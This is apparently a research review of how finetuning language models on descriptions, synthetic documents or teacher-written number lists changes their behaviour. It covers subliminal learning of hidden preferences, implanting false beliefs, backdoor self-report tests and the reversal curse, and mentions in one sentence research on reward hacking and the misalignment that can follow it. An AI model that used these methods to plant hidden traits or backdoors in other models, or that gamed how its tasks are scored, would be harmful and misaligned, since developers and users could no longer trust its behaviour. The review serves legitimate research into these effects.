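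When Blank and colleagues removed the vector from the prompted teacher's activations while the teacher wrote the lists, the student acquired almost none of the preference. When they added the vector to a teacher with no cat prompt, the student acquired a preference. They also reset a trained student's activations to the original model's values along the direction the student had learned, which removed over half of the trait. They accept that a single vector does not explain the whole effect.

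The vector also helps explain how number lists can transmit a preference. Adding it to the original model lowered the loss on the teacher's lists from 0.727 to 0.682 nats per token, about a third of the improvement from putting the cat prompt in front of them. Finetuning favours changes that make the lists easier to predict, and adding this vector is one such change. Students also learned random vectors used to steer the teacher, though this produced no recognisable trait. Across 16 animals, the better an animal's vector worked when added directly to the model, the more the student came to prefer that animal (a correlation of 0.75).

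The team found that gradients from the cat-loving teacher's lists had a weak but consistent component along the vector. They measured this in the activations, not in the weights, and they intervened on the teacher or the trained student, not on the gradients during training. The evidence that alignment causes the trait is therefore less direct than in the digit network. It is also unclear whether the mechanism is the same. When Blank and colleagues trained only the biases of a digit network, the closest such a network comes to learning a steering vector, the student's accuracy stayed near 10%.

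### Does it need LoRA or Adam?

Two papers reported that subliminal learning depends on the finetuning method, though they disagreed about the optimiser. It is not obvious why the method should matter if ordinary gradient steps cause the effect. Blank and colleagues could produce it from prompted teachers only with LoRA and an optimiser such as Adam. Plain gradient descent failed even when it reached the same training loss. They traced the failure to a small fraction of LoRA weights whose very large gradients dominate each step and obscure the signal. Freezing those weights and training the rest at the same learning rate restored the effect, so Adam seems to matter mainly because it limits the updates to those weights.

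Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, agreed about full finetuning but found that plain gradient descent worked about as well as Adam. Blank and colleagues tried that setting and could not reproduce the result. Nief and colleagues think the deciding factor is the rank of the LoRA addition, which limits how complex a change it can make. On Qwen2.5-7B, the preference for cats peaked at 39.0% at rank 8 and fell to 1.8% at rank 512, below the untrained model's 9.5%. The preference for eagles was 22.8% at rank 8, 71.9% at rank 128 and 6.5% at rank 512.

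In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) replied that neither restriction is fundamental. They trained a steering vector to make a model produce a chosen word or phrase, then used the model with that vector as the teacher. On four models, the student picked up the bias toward that word or phrase under both full finetuning with Adam and LoRA with plain gradient descent. They did not report results for full finetuning with plain gradient descent.

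| Study | Source of the teacher's trait | Full finetuning | LoRA with plain gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank and colleagues | System prompt | No transfer | No transfer |
| Blank and colleagues | Steering vector | Transfer, but weaker than with LoRA | – |
| Nief and colleagues | System prompt | No transfer | Transfer |
| Morgulis and Hewitt | Trained steering vector | Transfer | Transfer |

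Much of the disagreement disappears when steered and prompted teachers are considered separately. Both papers that tested steered teachers under full finetuning found that they can pass on a bias. The two negative results for prompted teachers still hold. Morgulis and Hewitt themselves found clear transfer from prompted teachers only in Qwen, among the same four models.

The results truly conflict only for plain gradient descent with prompted teachers, and the learning rate may explain why. Morgulis and Hewitt needed a rate of 0.3 for Qwen, 1,500 times their rate for Adam, and found it only after a search. The learning rate might also explain the dependence on rank. Nief and colleagues list one rate for their LoRA runs, and Morgulis and Hewitt cite a July 2026 post by Lawrence Feng, who reports the effect at every rank when the learning rate and amount of data are suitable. In the experiments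 by Nief and colleagues, most of the variation between runs came from which lists the teacher happened to write. On this evidence, it is too strong to call the effect a "LoRA artifact" in general, although it does seem fragile with prompted teachers.

### The role of the shared prompt

Nief and colleagues also found that the trait can depend heavily on the system prompt. They finetuned one student on a wolf-loving teacher's lists, using a system prompt that identified it as ChatGPT. At rank 8, the student named the wolf in 97.9% of answers under that prompt, but in only 0.9% under Qwen's default prompt. Before finetuning, the model named the wolf in 8.9% of answers under the default prompt. Students of a cat-loving teacher showed no preference for cats even when they were both finetuned and tested with the ChatGPT prompt.

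To locate the effect, the team switched the LoRA addition on and off at individual tokens. For students finetuned with the default prompt, switching it on only at the word "Qwen" preserved most of the preference for cats and eagles, while switching it on at every other token preserved very little. Most of the effect came from feedforward blocks in the first half of the layers, where models also tend to add known facts about a person or thing to the representation of its name.

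This makes subliminal learning a less clear case than it first appears. No training text included the statement that Qwen loves cats, but the student may have learned something close to that and attached it to the name. If so, the student retrieves the association whenever the name comes up, as in the recall account, except that the association didn't come from a sentence in the training text.

Gradient overlap could also explain why the prompt matters. Gradients overlap more when activations are similar, and in these models the activations at a token depend only on that token and the text before it. The activations at every token of an opening system prompt are therefore identical whether a list of numbers or a question about animals follows. An update at those tokens carries over fully from the number lists to the animal questions, while a different prompt changes the activations and reduces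 the overlap. Both explanations fit the experiments, and they may describe the same process, one in terms of training and the other in terms of what the trained model does.

For Pangolin, a description in an ordinary document and a user's request in a chat usually don't share such an opening. Both contain the name, but the text before it differs. This could be one reason why training on descriptions alone has such weak effects.

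### Influence that outlasts the training texts

The first-order formula assumes that a training step has no further effect once the weights have moved. But Adam also keeps a running average of past gradients, called the first moment, which affects later steps. Xu (2026), in *Stored in Optimizer State, Valued by Later Training*, examined how much this matters. In the main experiments, Xu trained a Qwen model with half a billion weights on number lists from a teacher model with a preference for owls, and a matched copy on lists from a neutral teacher, then trained both on other data.

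When Xu copied only the first moment from the owl run into the neutral run, the model's outputs did not change at first, but over the following steps its weights and activations drifted from those of an untouched copy. Copying the weights and the first moment together reproduced nearly all of the difference between the runs. Plain gradient descent keeps no first moment, and each text changes the weights immediately.

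The later data could reverse the effect. Xu applied three deliberately constructed continuations to the same stored difference and measured the model's log-likelihood of "owl" relative to a reference word. The mean effects over seven runs were −0.658, +0.008 and +0.658. The sign also varied across ordinary continuations with randomly ordered data, where 29 effects were positive and 13 were negative.

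The mathematics extends the first-order formula to a whole training run. Let d_t be the change in the gradient at step t that comes from using the owl lists instead of the neutral ones, and let λ_t be the rate at which the final measurement would change if the gradient at step t changed. To first order, the total effect is

Σₜ ⟨λ_t, d_t⟩

For a single step of plain gradient descent, λ is −η∇s, so the sum reduces to −η⟨∇s, d⟩. For earlier steps in a longer run, λ_t also depends on the optimiser and on all later training data. Xu used these quantities to predict the sign of the effect correctly for all 42 ordinary continuations.

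The language models in the study had at most 1.1 billion parameters, and the continuations lasted eight or sixteen steps, so it is unclear how much the stored average matters over thousands of steps. At Adam's usual setting, a gradient's weight in the average shrinks by a tenth per step, to about 8% of its initial value after 24 steps. The dependence on later data may matter more for descriptions, because developers usually train the model on other data afterwards. A description that aligned well with German replies when the model trained on it could end up having no effect on them, or the opposite effect.

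### What carries over to descriptions

Given the digit experiment, the fact that a description and a German reply must have almost perpendicular gradients doesn't count against the direct-update account. But the guarantee that the alignment is positive doesn't carry over to finetuning on descriptions, because it depends on the student imitating a teacher that started from the same weights.

Subliminal learning is also a possible confound in experiments on descriptions. Blank and colleagues transmitted a preference for tigers to Llama-3.1-8B through paraphrases of ordinary instructions and answers, after filtering out references to the trait, so meaningful text can carry a hidden signal too. If a model instructed to act as Pangolin writes descriptions of Pangolin, and a copy of that model then trains on them, some of the effect may come from such a signal rather than from their content. Having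 an unrelated model or a person write the descriptions should largely avoid this.

The next experiment should run the removal test on descriptions in a language model, and the digit study suggests how to improve it. The experimenter should remove the component along ∇s whether it is positive or negative. They should remove it from Adam's finished step, because Adam's running average can bring the component back from earlier steps. A control run should remove an equally large component along some other gradient, such as the gradient for German replies from a different chatbot. An estimate of ∇s may be enough, since Kitkana and Arora estimated the digit gradient from a single batch of held-out images in their removal runs and still eliminated the effect.

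A sensible first test of the procedure would use number lists from a cat-loving teacher, in the same language model. No list states the preference, so if the removal works as it did for digits, the student should learn to predict the lists without showing any new liking for cats. If it fails, the method does not scale to language models, and a failure on descriptions would be little evidence of how descriptions work. If it succeeds, the experimenter can apply it to descriptions of Pangolin and test whether the model still knows their content.

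## What finetuning on documents leaves inside the model

Researchers can also look inside a finetuned model to see what the change in its weights does. After training on documents about Pangolin, the change might push the model's activations in much the same way whatever the text, so that the model leans towards German everywhere. This would be a changed tendency without a stored fact, as the direct-update account allows. Or the change might act mainly where the text mentions Pangolin, and add something specific there. That looks more like the lookup in the recall account, although neither pattern matches its account exactly.

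### Finetuning that one vector can replace

The best evidence for a general shift comes from Wang and colleagues, who found that finetuning on risky or safe choices pushed activations along nearly the same line in any text. They also studied three other tasks with the same model, Gemma 3 12B. In the Locations task, the training texts gave distances and directions between a city with a codename, such as "City 12345", and other cities, and the model then had to give the city's real name and facts about it. In the Functions task, the texts gave inputs and outputs of a function with a meaningless name, and the model had to define the function. In the backdoor task, the model learned to take risks only when the prompt contained a trigger, and was tested on whether it could report this.

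The team then froze the model's weights and trained a single vector added to the output of one feedforward block. On the tests for risky and safe choices, Locations and Functions, this vector matched or outperformed LoRA. On the backdoor task, both methods learned the behaviour almost perfectly but scored below the original model on the self-report test, so there was no successful self-report to explain.

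It is uncertain how far this applies to ordinary finetuning. On Locations and Functions, LoRA on all layers almost never passed the test, while LoRA on one well-chosen layer did much better, probably because it was less prone to overfitting. So for these two tasks, the vector explains only a restricted form of finetuning.

The vector is also not always constant across tokens. For Locations and Functions, Wang and colleagues added their trained vector only at the tokens of the codename. A vector that is added at "City 12345" and makes the model treat it as Tokyo is hardly a general shift. It plays the same role as Feng and colleagues' informative components, which map a name to the new fact about it.

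The algebra of LoRA shows how a single direction can serve either purpose. A rank-one addition changes a weight matrix W to W + baᵀ, where a and b are trained vectors. For an input x, the output becomes

Wx + (aᵀx) b

The layer always adds a multiple of b, and aᵀx determines the size of that multiple. If aᵀx is 2 at the word "Pangolin" and 0.01 at other words, b acts almost only at the name. If aᵀx is about the same everywhere, the layer adds a nearly constant shift. Wang and colleagues compared the directions of the vectors that LoRA added at different tokens, but this doesn't distinguish the two cases, because two vectors can point the same way even if one is 200 times as long. When they extracted the common direction from LoRA and added it unconditionally, it still worked on Functions in early layers, though less reliably. This is better evidence that the shift need not depend on the name.

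*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to models trained to write insecure code or to play a game in which they get the other player to say a secret word. The models were Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5-Coder models with 9 to 32 billion weights. The table gives the share of answers that showed awareness of the trained behaviour.

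| Method | Risky choices | Insecure code | Secret word "ring" | Secret word "spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA of rank 32 on all layers | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| LoRA of rank one on one layer | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Vector extracted from LoRA | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Vector trained directly | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

One vector recovers nearly all of the effect, although the rank-one scores are slightly inflated because they come from the best layer for each task. The vectors for risky choices and insecure code had cosines between −0.27 and 0.19, which Bozoukov and colleagues describe as near zero, but in a space of thousands of dimensions −0.27 is much further from zero than chance would produce. Removing one task's direction from the other's vector made little difference, so the models had not simply acquired a general readiness to describe themselves.

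In all these tasks, the model is trained on examples and tested on descriptions, while in the Pangolin case it is trained on descriptions and tested on behaviour. The tasks show that some vectors influence both what a model does and what it says about itself. Training on descriptions would still have to produce such a vector, and many others may also fit the training texts. For example, a vector might make sentences about Pangolin easier to predict without making Pangolin write German. When Wang and colleagues trained vectors for the same function five times, the vectors had low cosine similarity with one another. They also differed from the obvious candidate, the difference between the activations for the real function and those for its codename.

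### Traces in unrelated text

Experiments closer to the Pangolin case use synthetic document finetuning. A language model writes thousands of news articles, textbook passages and other documents that present a chosen claim as true, and the researchers finetune another model on them. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, looked for a general shift in 33 finetuned models, 20 of which had trained on such documents. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 samples of ordinary text and computed

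δ̄ⱼ = (1/N) Σᵢ [ hᵢⱼ(finetuned) − hᵢⱼ(original) ]

where N is the number of samples and hᵢⱼ is the middle-layer activation at token j of sample i. They did this for the first five tokens. If finetuning on documents about baking had only stored facts that the model looks up when cakes come up, this average should contain no trace of baking.

The average usually contained a trace of the training subject. The team read it by inserting it into a short prompt and noting which tokens the model then assigned high probability to. Between 20% and 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the training data, depending on the model and the kind of finetuning. Adding the average to a model's activations also made it produce text that resembled its training documents. For example, when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, a model trained on false facts about baking gave a baking method.

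The team then had GPT-5 investigate each model. When GPT-5 had these readings and could ask the model five questions, it identified the broad subject of the finetuning in 91% of cases, compared with 39% when it had 50 questions and no readings. Details were harder to find, and GPT-5 scored at least four points out of five for only 30% of the models. The shift evidently contains more information about the subject of the documents than about what they claim.

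Gradients can explain the shift. A bias towards baking lowers the loss on every document about baking, so the documents' gradients share a component that increases this bias, even where they otherwise differ. To test whether the bias lowered the loss, Minder and colleagues replaced the part of each activation along δ̄ with the original model's value. This raised the loss on the training documents in all three models they tried. On ordinary text, it lowered the loss for a Qwen and a Llama model, which suggests that the bias was a form of overfitting. For a Gemma model, it raised the loss on ordinary text slightly, but no more than the same replacement along control directions.

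Mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of the trace. The team kept 40,000 documents on each subject and added up to 80,000 samples of web text. Even one web sample for every ten documents weakened the trace considerably, and with equal numbers of each, the investigator's average score never exceeded two out of five. In Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest amount of web text reduced the trace to the baseline, but the model also learned the false facts less well. This drop in learning was much smaller in Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 3 1B.

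The number of documents stayed the same, so the models had as many chances to learn the facts as before. The web text mainly penalised a shift towards baking in all text. How well Qwen and Gemma learned the facts therefore seems to have depended little on that general shift. Berglund and colleagues' chatbot descriptions likewise kept most of their effect when ordinary web text made up 80% of the data, which is hard to explain if the effect came from a shift present in all text. However, an average over the first few tokens of web text could miss a shift that appears only in replies to users.

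### How deeply a model believes an implanted fact

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, asked whether models repeat implanted facts or treat them like other knowledge. They finetuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 synthetic documents about one false claim, mixed with 40,000 web documents. Each synthetic document began with a fixed tag that was excluded from the loss. Without the tag and the web text, the models brought up the claim in answers to unrelated questions, which is another sign of a general shift.

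The team did this for 24 claims, ranging from plausible recent events to an inverse cube law of gravity. One claim was that cakes bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. To test generality, the researchers gave the model tasks in which the claim mattered only indirectly, such as writing code for a smart oven. They also asked about consequences, such as safety rules in commercial bakeries, and asked for rough estimates, such as a bakery's budget for equipment maintenance. Another model judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the truth.

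To test robustness, they told the model that it had just trained on something false and should reason from first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that repeated the claim, and had another model argue against the claim for four turns.

The finetuned models used most of the false facts when answering indirect questions and usually stuck to them under pressure. The exceptions were mainly claims that contradict basic science or history. The model finetuned on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Models given only a persuasive prompt did about as well on the indirect questions but often abandoned the claim when challenged. AlphaEdit, a method that edits chosen weights directly, did poorly throughout.

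Success on the indirect questions fits the recall account better than a constant shift. Suppose finetuning had added a fixed vector v to the activations at one layer. To first order, the log-odds of the answer to question i would change by

⟨∇sᵢ, v⟩

where ∇sᵢ is now the gradient with respect to the activations. In the oven code, v has to favour "450" over "350". In a recipe in Celsius it has to favour about 230 over about 180, and in the maintenance estimate it has to favour a larger sum. It should not favour "450" for the price of a bicycle. A vector with thousands of entries might satisfy all these conditions, but nothing in next-token training on documents aims at questions that the documents don't cover. If the model instead retrieves "450" when cakes come up, the abilities it already had for converting units and estimating costs can do the rest.

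One weakness of the argument is that the documents presented the claim together with supporting details and implications, so training may have changed some of the indirect answers directly. When the team held the number of documents fixed and generated them from a wider range of instructions, answers to direct questions barely improved, but indirect use of the claim improved greatly. This is consistent with the weakness above, since more varied documents might cover more of the claim's consequences, but training on them might instead store the claim in a more usable form.

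The other weakness is that a constant vector could carry the fact itself, much as a sentence at the start of every prompt would, and later layers could use the fact only when it was relevant. The prompted models' success on the indirect questions shows that having the fact always present can be enough to answer them. But a model that works this way would still compute its answer from the content of a stored claim, so it would be closer to the recall account than to a changed tendency.

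Slocum and colleagues also tried LoRA additions of rank one. After one pass through the 40,000 documents, belief in the claims was much weaker than with the usual rank of 64, but ten passes produced strong belief. A rank-one addition can still act only in text about cakes, because its size depends on aᵀx, so this result does not show that a constant steering vector is enough. A direct test would be to train only a fixed vector on the cake documents and then ask the same indirect questions. If the vector did as well as LoRA, the number of different answers that a fact supports would no longer be evidence against a constant shift.

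### Reading the fact from activations and weights

The model's activations also offer evidence about what it treats as true. Slocum and colleagues trained a linear probe to separate true from false answers to general-knowledge questions, then applied it to the implanted claims. A model passed only if the probe classified the false claim as true and the original fact as false, so a model that had become more inclined to treat everything as true would fail. The models finetuned on documents usually passed, except on the least plausible claims, and so did models that had the claims only in their prompts.

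The team used a stricter probe to look for any remaining difference between implanted falsehoods and real knowledge. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in one copy of Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 subjects that they had not implanted. They trained the probe on 59 of these 60 subjects and tested it on the remaining one. The probe identified most of the false facts, but missed all the false claims about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. It may have detected something other than disbelief, because the synthetic documents contained more words of surprise than ordinary web text.

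Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, checked more directly whether the change is specific to one fact. They used a linear map to translate middle-layer activations of Qwen3-8B into words, then measured how often words such as "false" and "incorrect" appeared while the model processed an answer. A model finetuned on documents about one false fact showed few such words for that fact, but continued to show them for other false facts. A general loss of scepticism cannot explain this difference. (For the other facts, the researchers fed the model answers from a different finetuned model, because it would not assert those facts itself, so the comparison isn't perfectly matched.)

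Models finetuned on documents about a single fact also lost much of their ability to tell real things from invented ones. Sutradhar and Roger asked them whether 24 real and 24 fictional people, places and things were real or fictional, and compared the probability of "real" for the two groups. Finetuning on documents therefore seems to leave both a change tied to the claim and a broader change in what the model classifies as real. Neither study removed the representation of the fact to see whether behaviour changed, so we don't know how much the answers depend on it.

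A model trained to describe weight updates can be used without choosing a test text. The one that Chen and colleagues trained described few updates correctly, but its predictions still depended on their content. When they replaced an update with another of the same type, the log-probability of the original update's correct description fell by an average of 0.1255 nats per token, which makes a 20-token description about 12 times less likely. The updates must therefore contain information about what each one taught, beyond what all updates of that type share.

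The reader described behaviours correctly more often than facts. This might be because a behavioural update changes the response to many prompts, while a factual update matters for only a few. But behaviours are also easier to describe loosely, whereas a fact needs the right name or number. The difference is therefore weak evidence that the two kinds of update work differently, and it doesn't show which kind would result from finetuning on a description of a behaviour.

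### Traits that appear only with the right cue

Training on documents can also leave a link between behaviours that doesn't show in ordinary answers. Hahm and colleagues used documents about, for instance, a character who loves owls and acacia trees. These had no visible effect until finetuning on one trait brought out the other. The direct-update account could explain this without recall if the documents had aligned the gradients of the two behaviours.

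However, the same effect appeared without further finetuning. After training Qwen3.5-9B on the documents, Hahm and colleagues prompted it to express one trait and tested for the other. The second trait appeared in 56%, 47% and 45% of answers for the three characters, compared with 0% when a model not trained on the documents received the same prompts. Since the weights did not change after training on the documents, they must already have contained the link between the traits, and prompting for one trait was enough to bring out the other. A general shift towards acacia trees should have been visible without a prompt about owls, unless it was too small to affect the counts of answers.

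Links could also form a chain. When some documents paired the first trait with the second and others paired the second with a third, later finetuning on the first trait brought out the third in 64% to 100% of answers, even though no document described the first and third together. The model may have recalled one character from the first trait and another from the second, or it may have followed a chain of learned associations between behaviours without recalling any statement.

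The links were fairly specific. Finetuning on a similar trait, such as a love of eagles instead of owls, brought out the second trait in at most 10% of answers, compared with 49% to 93% for the trait in the documents. For the owl character, the finetuned model may have learned this specificity from the documents, because Hahm and colleagues had instructed the model that wrote them to include the rule that anyone who prefers a different animal also prefers a different tree.

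They also extracted a steering vector for the first trait and added it to the model's activations. At the best layer and strength for each character, the second trait appeared in 60% to 90% of answers. The range was still 60% to 80% after they removed the vector's component along the second trait's direction, so the documents had done more than make the two directions overlap. Later layers may have turned a preference for owls, for example, into one for acacias, which resembles retrieval.

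### Effects that fade with distance

If a model had stored a fact and could use it freely, the fact should affect the model's behaviour wherever it is relevant. According to *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, finetuning on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis changed the sentiment of answers to directly related questions. It did not change answers to loosely related questions or behaviour on practical tasks. The effects of finetuning on liberal or conservative conversations also weakened as the test topics became less related to the conversations, but this finetuning did change behaviour on a practical task that tested for gender bias.

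This result may not conflict with the success of Slocum and colleagues' models on indirect tasks, because the tasks differ. Someone who believes that cakes bake at 450 °F has to write different code for an oven. A belief about factory farming doesn't dictate a particular action, so a model might recall the fact perfectly without acting on it. The conversations were also closer to demonstrations of political attitudes than to statements of fact.

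Finding that the effect of finetuning fades on questions further from the documents does little to distinguish the recall account from the direct-update account. A remote question may fail to prompt the fact, as the recall account allows, or its gradient may barely overlap with those of the documents, as the direct-update account allows. Even a constant vector would affect some answers more than others, because ⟨∇sᵢ, v⟩ depends on the question.

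A useful comparison would put the same facts in the original model's prompt. If its behaviour on the remote tasks still didn't change, the facts would probably not be a strong enough reason to act differently. If it did change, the finetuned model would be failing to retrieve or apply something it had learned. This comparison would be informative in the setting of *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), where about 56,000 documents presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) as compatible with good behaviour, much as earlier researchers had done in prompts. According to the paper's title, the documents did not protect a model from the broader misalignment that can follow from reward hacking.

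## When descriptions change behaviour and when they fail to

Training on descriptions changes a model's behaviour under some conditions but not others. A condition that only one of the two accounts can explain is evidence for that account, but most of the known conditions fit both.

### One sentence repeated, or many wordings

In the chatbot experiment, the model succeeded only when the training texts varied in wording. Berglund and colleagues kept the number of texts fixed and changed how many were rewordings. With only identical copies, accuracy was about 0%, even though the data included demonstrations of the auxiliary chatbots' tasks. When just one text in ten was a rewording, accuracy was significantly above the untrained model's 2%.

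*Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (Saka, 2026) examines what a model learns from a single repeated sentence. Saka trained Qwen models on new facts, updating only the output weights of the feedforward blocks in the last quarter of the layers. After one gradient step on a fact, Qwen3-4B recalled it 3% of the time, about as often as without training on it. After 20 passes over the same sentence, it completed the original wording correctly every time, but a rewording only half the time.

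The format of the question also mattered. On another set of facts, Qwen3.8-27B correctly answered 78% of reworded questions when they were laid out plainly, like the training text, but only 30% when they were in a chat format. With the fact in the prompt, it answered 80% correctly in the chat format. Most of what the model learned from the repeated text was therefore tied to the text's layout.

Both accounts can explain why repetition fails. The model may have stored the fact under a cue too narrow for a user's request to trigger, or the updates may have mostly changed weights that help predict the sentence's own wording. The failure of a single step is weak evidence against the direct-update account, because counting correct answers would not detect the tiny shift that account predicts.

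In *Programming by Backprop*, Cook and colleagues also found variety essential, but they varied the request placed before each piece of training code. Their models learned procedures from Python code, and each piece got one request template chosen at random from 20. The requests therefore varied between procedures, not between wordings of the same procedure, which makes the benefit hard to explain as a sum of separate gradient contributions from many rewordings. More likely, variety keeps the model from tying what it learns to one format, which would help under either account.

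Gradient steps can also change what a model writes without teaching it what the text says. In Saka's main experiment, a model read a long book in short chunks and took one step after each. Qwen3-1.7B became better at predicting the rest of the book for all 98 books, by an average of 0.216 nats per token. But in similar tests, models did not become better at answering questions about text they could no longer see. On one such test, Qwen3-4B scored 32% without the updates, 31% with them, and 84% with the whole text in view. Saka concludes that the updates taught vocabulary and style. (Models with a different attention design gained less than 1% even in prediction.)

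This is a direct change in a tendency, with no sign of recall. For Pangolin, however, such a change would work against the described behaviour, because training on a description written in English should make English more likely.

### Word order and the reversal curse

Rewordings do not help if they all state the fact in the opposite order from the test. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) finetuned GPT-3-175B on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", with 30 rewordings of each fact, all in the same order. When the description came first in training, the model gave the right name 96.7% of the time if the test used the same order and 0.1% if the test reversed it. When the name came first in training, accuracy was 50.0% in the same order and 0.0% in reverse. Adding other facts to the training data in both orders did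 not help.

The researchers also checked whether the correct name had become any more likely after its description. In 12 runs across four model sizes, they found no significant difference in likelihood between the correct name and a random one. A single run could easily have missed a small effect, because the reported p-values imply standard errors of roughly 0.5 to 1.6 nats. It would often have missed an effect the size of the 0.58 nats that Meinke and Evans found for refusals. But the correct name was slightly less likely than the random one in 11 of the 12 runs, so the runs together show no sign of a small increase.

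Another experiment in the same paper is closer to the Pangolin case because its training texts were instructions for how to behave. It finetuned Llama-1 models on instructions covering 1,100 question-answer pairs. In one version of the data, each instruction gave the question first and then the answer the model should give. In the other version, the answer came first. For 1,000 of the pairs, the data also included an example of the question followed by its answer. On the remaining 100 pairs, models scored above 80% when the instructions put the question first and below 7%, which was probably chance, when they put the answer first.

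A description therefore has to mention the cue before the behaviour. "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German" does this, but "Want German? Talk to Pangolin" puts the behaviour first, so it may have contributed little to the success of the chatbot experiment.

Berglund and colleagues suggest that the gradient update is "myopic". An update on "A is B" may add information about B to the model's representation of A, because that helps predict B. Adding information about A to the representation of B does not lower the loss on that example, even if it would be useful later. They note that this does not rule out a model that has learned to store such facts in both directions.

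Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, make the point precise for a very simple model. The score for token y after token x is

l(y | x) = xᵀΘy

where x and y are fixed vectors for the tokens and Θ is a trained matrix. If each token's vector has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, the score for B after A is the entry Θ_AB, and the score for A after B is Θ_BA. These are different weights, so the two gradients are perpendicular. For random vectors with enough dimensions, Zhu and colleagues prove that with high probability

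L_rev(t) / L_rev(0) ≥ ( L(t) / L(0) )^ε

where L is the training loss, L_rev is the loss on the reversed pair, t is training time and ε is a small positive number. With ε = 0.01, the training loss can fall to a thousandth of its initial value while the reversed loss stays above 93% of its own. This holds even if every other pair appears in both orders.

That last condition need not conflict with Huang and colleagues' model, in which a few examples of people who live in Paris and speak French were enough to link the city to the language. The same city and language recurred for several people, so training could align the weights for the two, whereas a new name and a new description have no earlier pair that links them.

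The failure in both directions also fits the kernel view, in which effects on losses are symmetric.

### When the two directions share weights

The reversal curse is much weaker in masked diffusion models, which learn to fill in hidden words from the text on both sides. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (Jeon, Shin and colleagues, 2026) explains this by gradient alignment. When the model trains on "A is B" with A hidden, it learns to predict A from a B that comes later. To answer the reversed question, it must predict A from a B that comes earlier.

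In their one-layer model, B adds αY_AB to the score for A. The weight Y_AB is the same wherever B appears, and α is how much attention the model pays to B. For the weights Y_B that connect B to all possible answers, they show that

⟨∇L_fwd, ∇L_rev⟩ = α_fwd α_rev ⟨p_fwd − e_A, p_rev − e_A⟩ > 0

where p_fwd and p_rev are the predicted probabilities in the two orders, and e_A has a 1 for A and zeros elsewhere. The inner product on the right is positive because both predictions give A too little probability and every other token too much. A small step on these weights that improves the forward prediction therefore improves the reversed one.

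They then trained one-layer models on pairs of letters in the forward order only, with three ways of encoding position. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Position encoding | Forward, 10 tokens | Reversed, 10 tokens | Forward, 20 tokens | Reversed, 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned absolute | 98.3 | 11.5 | 97.8 | 27.8 |
| RoPE | 99.3 | 43.1 | 97.4 | 55.7 |
| ALiBi | 99.7 | 99.8 | 99.5 | 99.5 |

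A comparable next-token model scored over 99% forward and 0% reversed. Absolute encoding mixes position into what the model stores about B, so the two orders share less and transfer is worst. Comparing the three encodings comes close to intervening on gradient overlap, since all three models learned the forward task about equally well. But models with RoPE and ALiBi both store the link between B and A independently of position. They differ in how similarly they attend to B in the two orders, so their difference in transfer probably comes from retrieval. Jeon and colleagues describe the mechanism as storage and retrieval, even though their theorem is about gradients.

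The result is consistent with the remark about myopic updates, because masked training rewards predicting A from B. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, likewise find that models answer reversed questions only if training required them to predict the missing name. The internal representations they examined look like separate entries for the two directions, with little evidence of one shared fact. Other remedies also change what the model has to predict. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, train on each text forwards and backwards, keeping names intact. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on a reversal task for GLM, which has a different training objective, and 0% for Llama.

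The reversal curse is evidence against one version of the recall account, in which models retrieve a whole statement and reason from it as they would from a statement in the prompt. Models can easily reverse a fact in the prompt, so if this version were right, they would also be able to reverse stored facts. A one-way lookup from "Pangolin" to "German" fits the evidence better and is enough to produce the behaviour. The direct-update account must also be limited to one direction. An update changes what the model predicts from the concept that came first, without linking the two concepts in general.

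### Reciting a description without acting on it

Even the smallest models in the chatbot experiment could recite descriptions, but acting on them depended much more on model size. According to the recall account, acting on a description takes an extra step, which small models may be bad at. Small models also did worse than large ones when the description was in the prompt, so at least part of the gap comes from difficulty with the tasks themselves.

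Under the direct-update account, even a capable model would show a gap between learning a description and acting on it, because training lowers the loss on the description directly but changes the behaviour only as far as their gradients overlap. To estimate how much of the gap this account is needed to explain, one could divide each model's accuracy after finetuning by its accuracy with the description in the prompt. If the ratio were the same at every model size, weak skills could explain the whole trend with size.

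Saka tested whether Qwen3-8B could judge if sets of three whole numbers obeyed a hidden rule. The score is the probability that the model ranks a random set that obeys the rule above one that does not, so guessing gives 0.5. After 20 training passes over a sentence stating the rule, the model could recite the rule perfectly but scored 0.50. Weak skills cannot explain this failure, because the model scored 0.85 when the rule was in the prompt.

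Saka compared this with training on behaviour. The model first judged new sets of numbers with the rule in its prompt, then was trained to give the same judgements without the rule. Training on these demonstrations worked.

| Training | Score after training | Score with the rule in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of the rule, late feedforward weights | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| The model's own judgements, late feedforward weights | 0.86 | 0.88 |
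| The model's own judgements, LoRA on all layers | 0.83 | 0.84 |

The recall account can explain the failure by where the rule was stored. Only late layers changed, and Feng and colleagues found that a model can recite a fact stored in late layers but struggles to use it in further steps. The failure is harder to explain on the direct-update account. The second row shows that changes to the same weights could produce the behaviour, but the description's gradient apparently did not point towards those changes.

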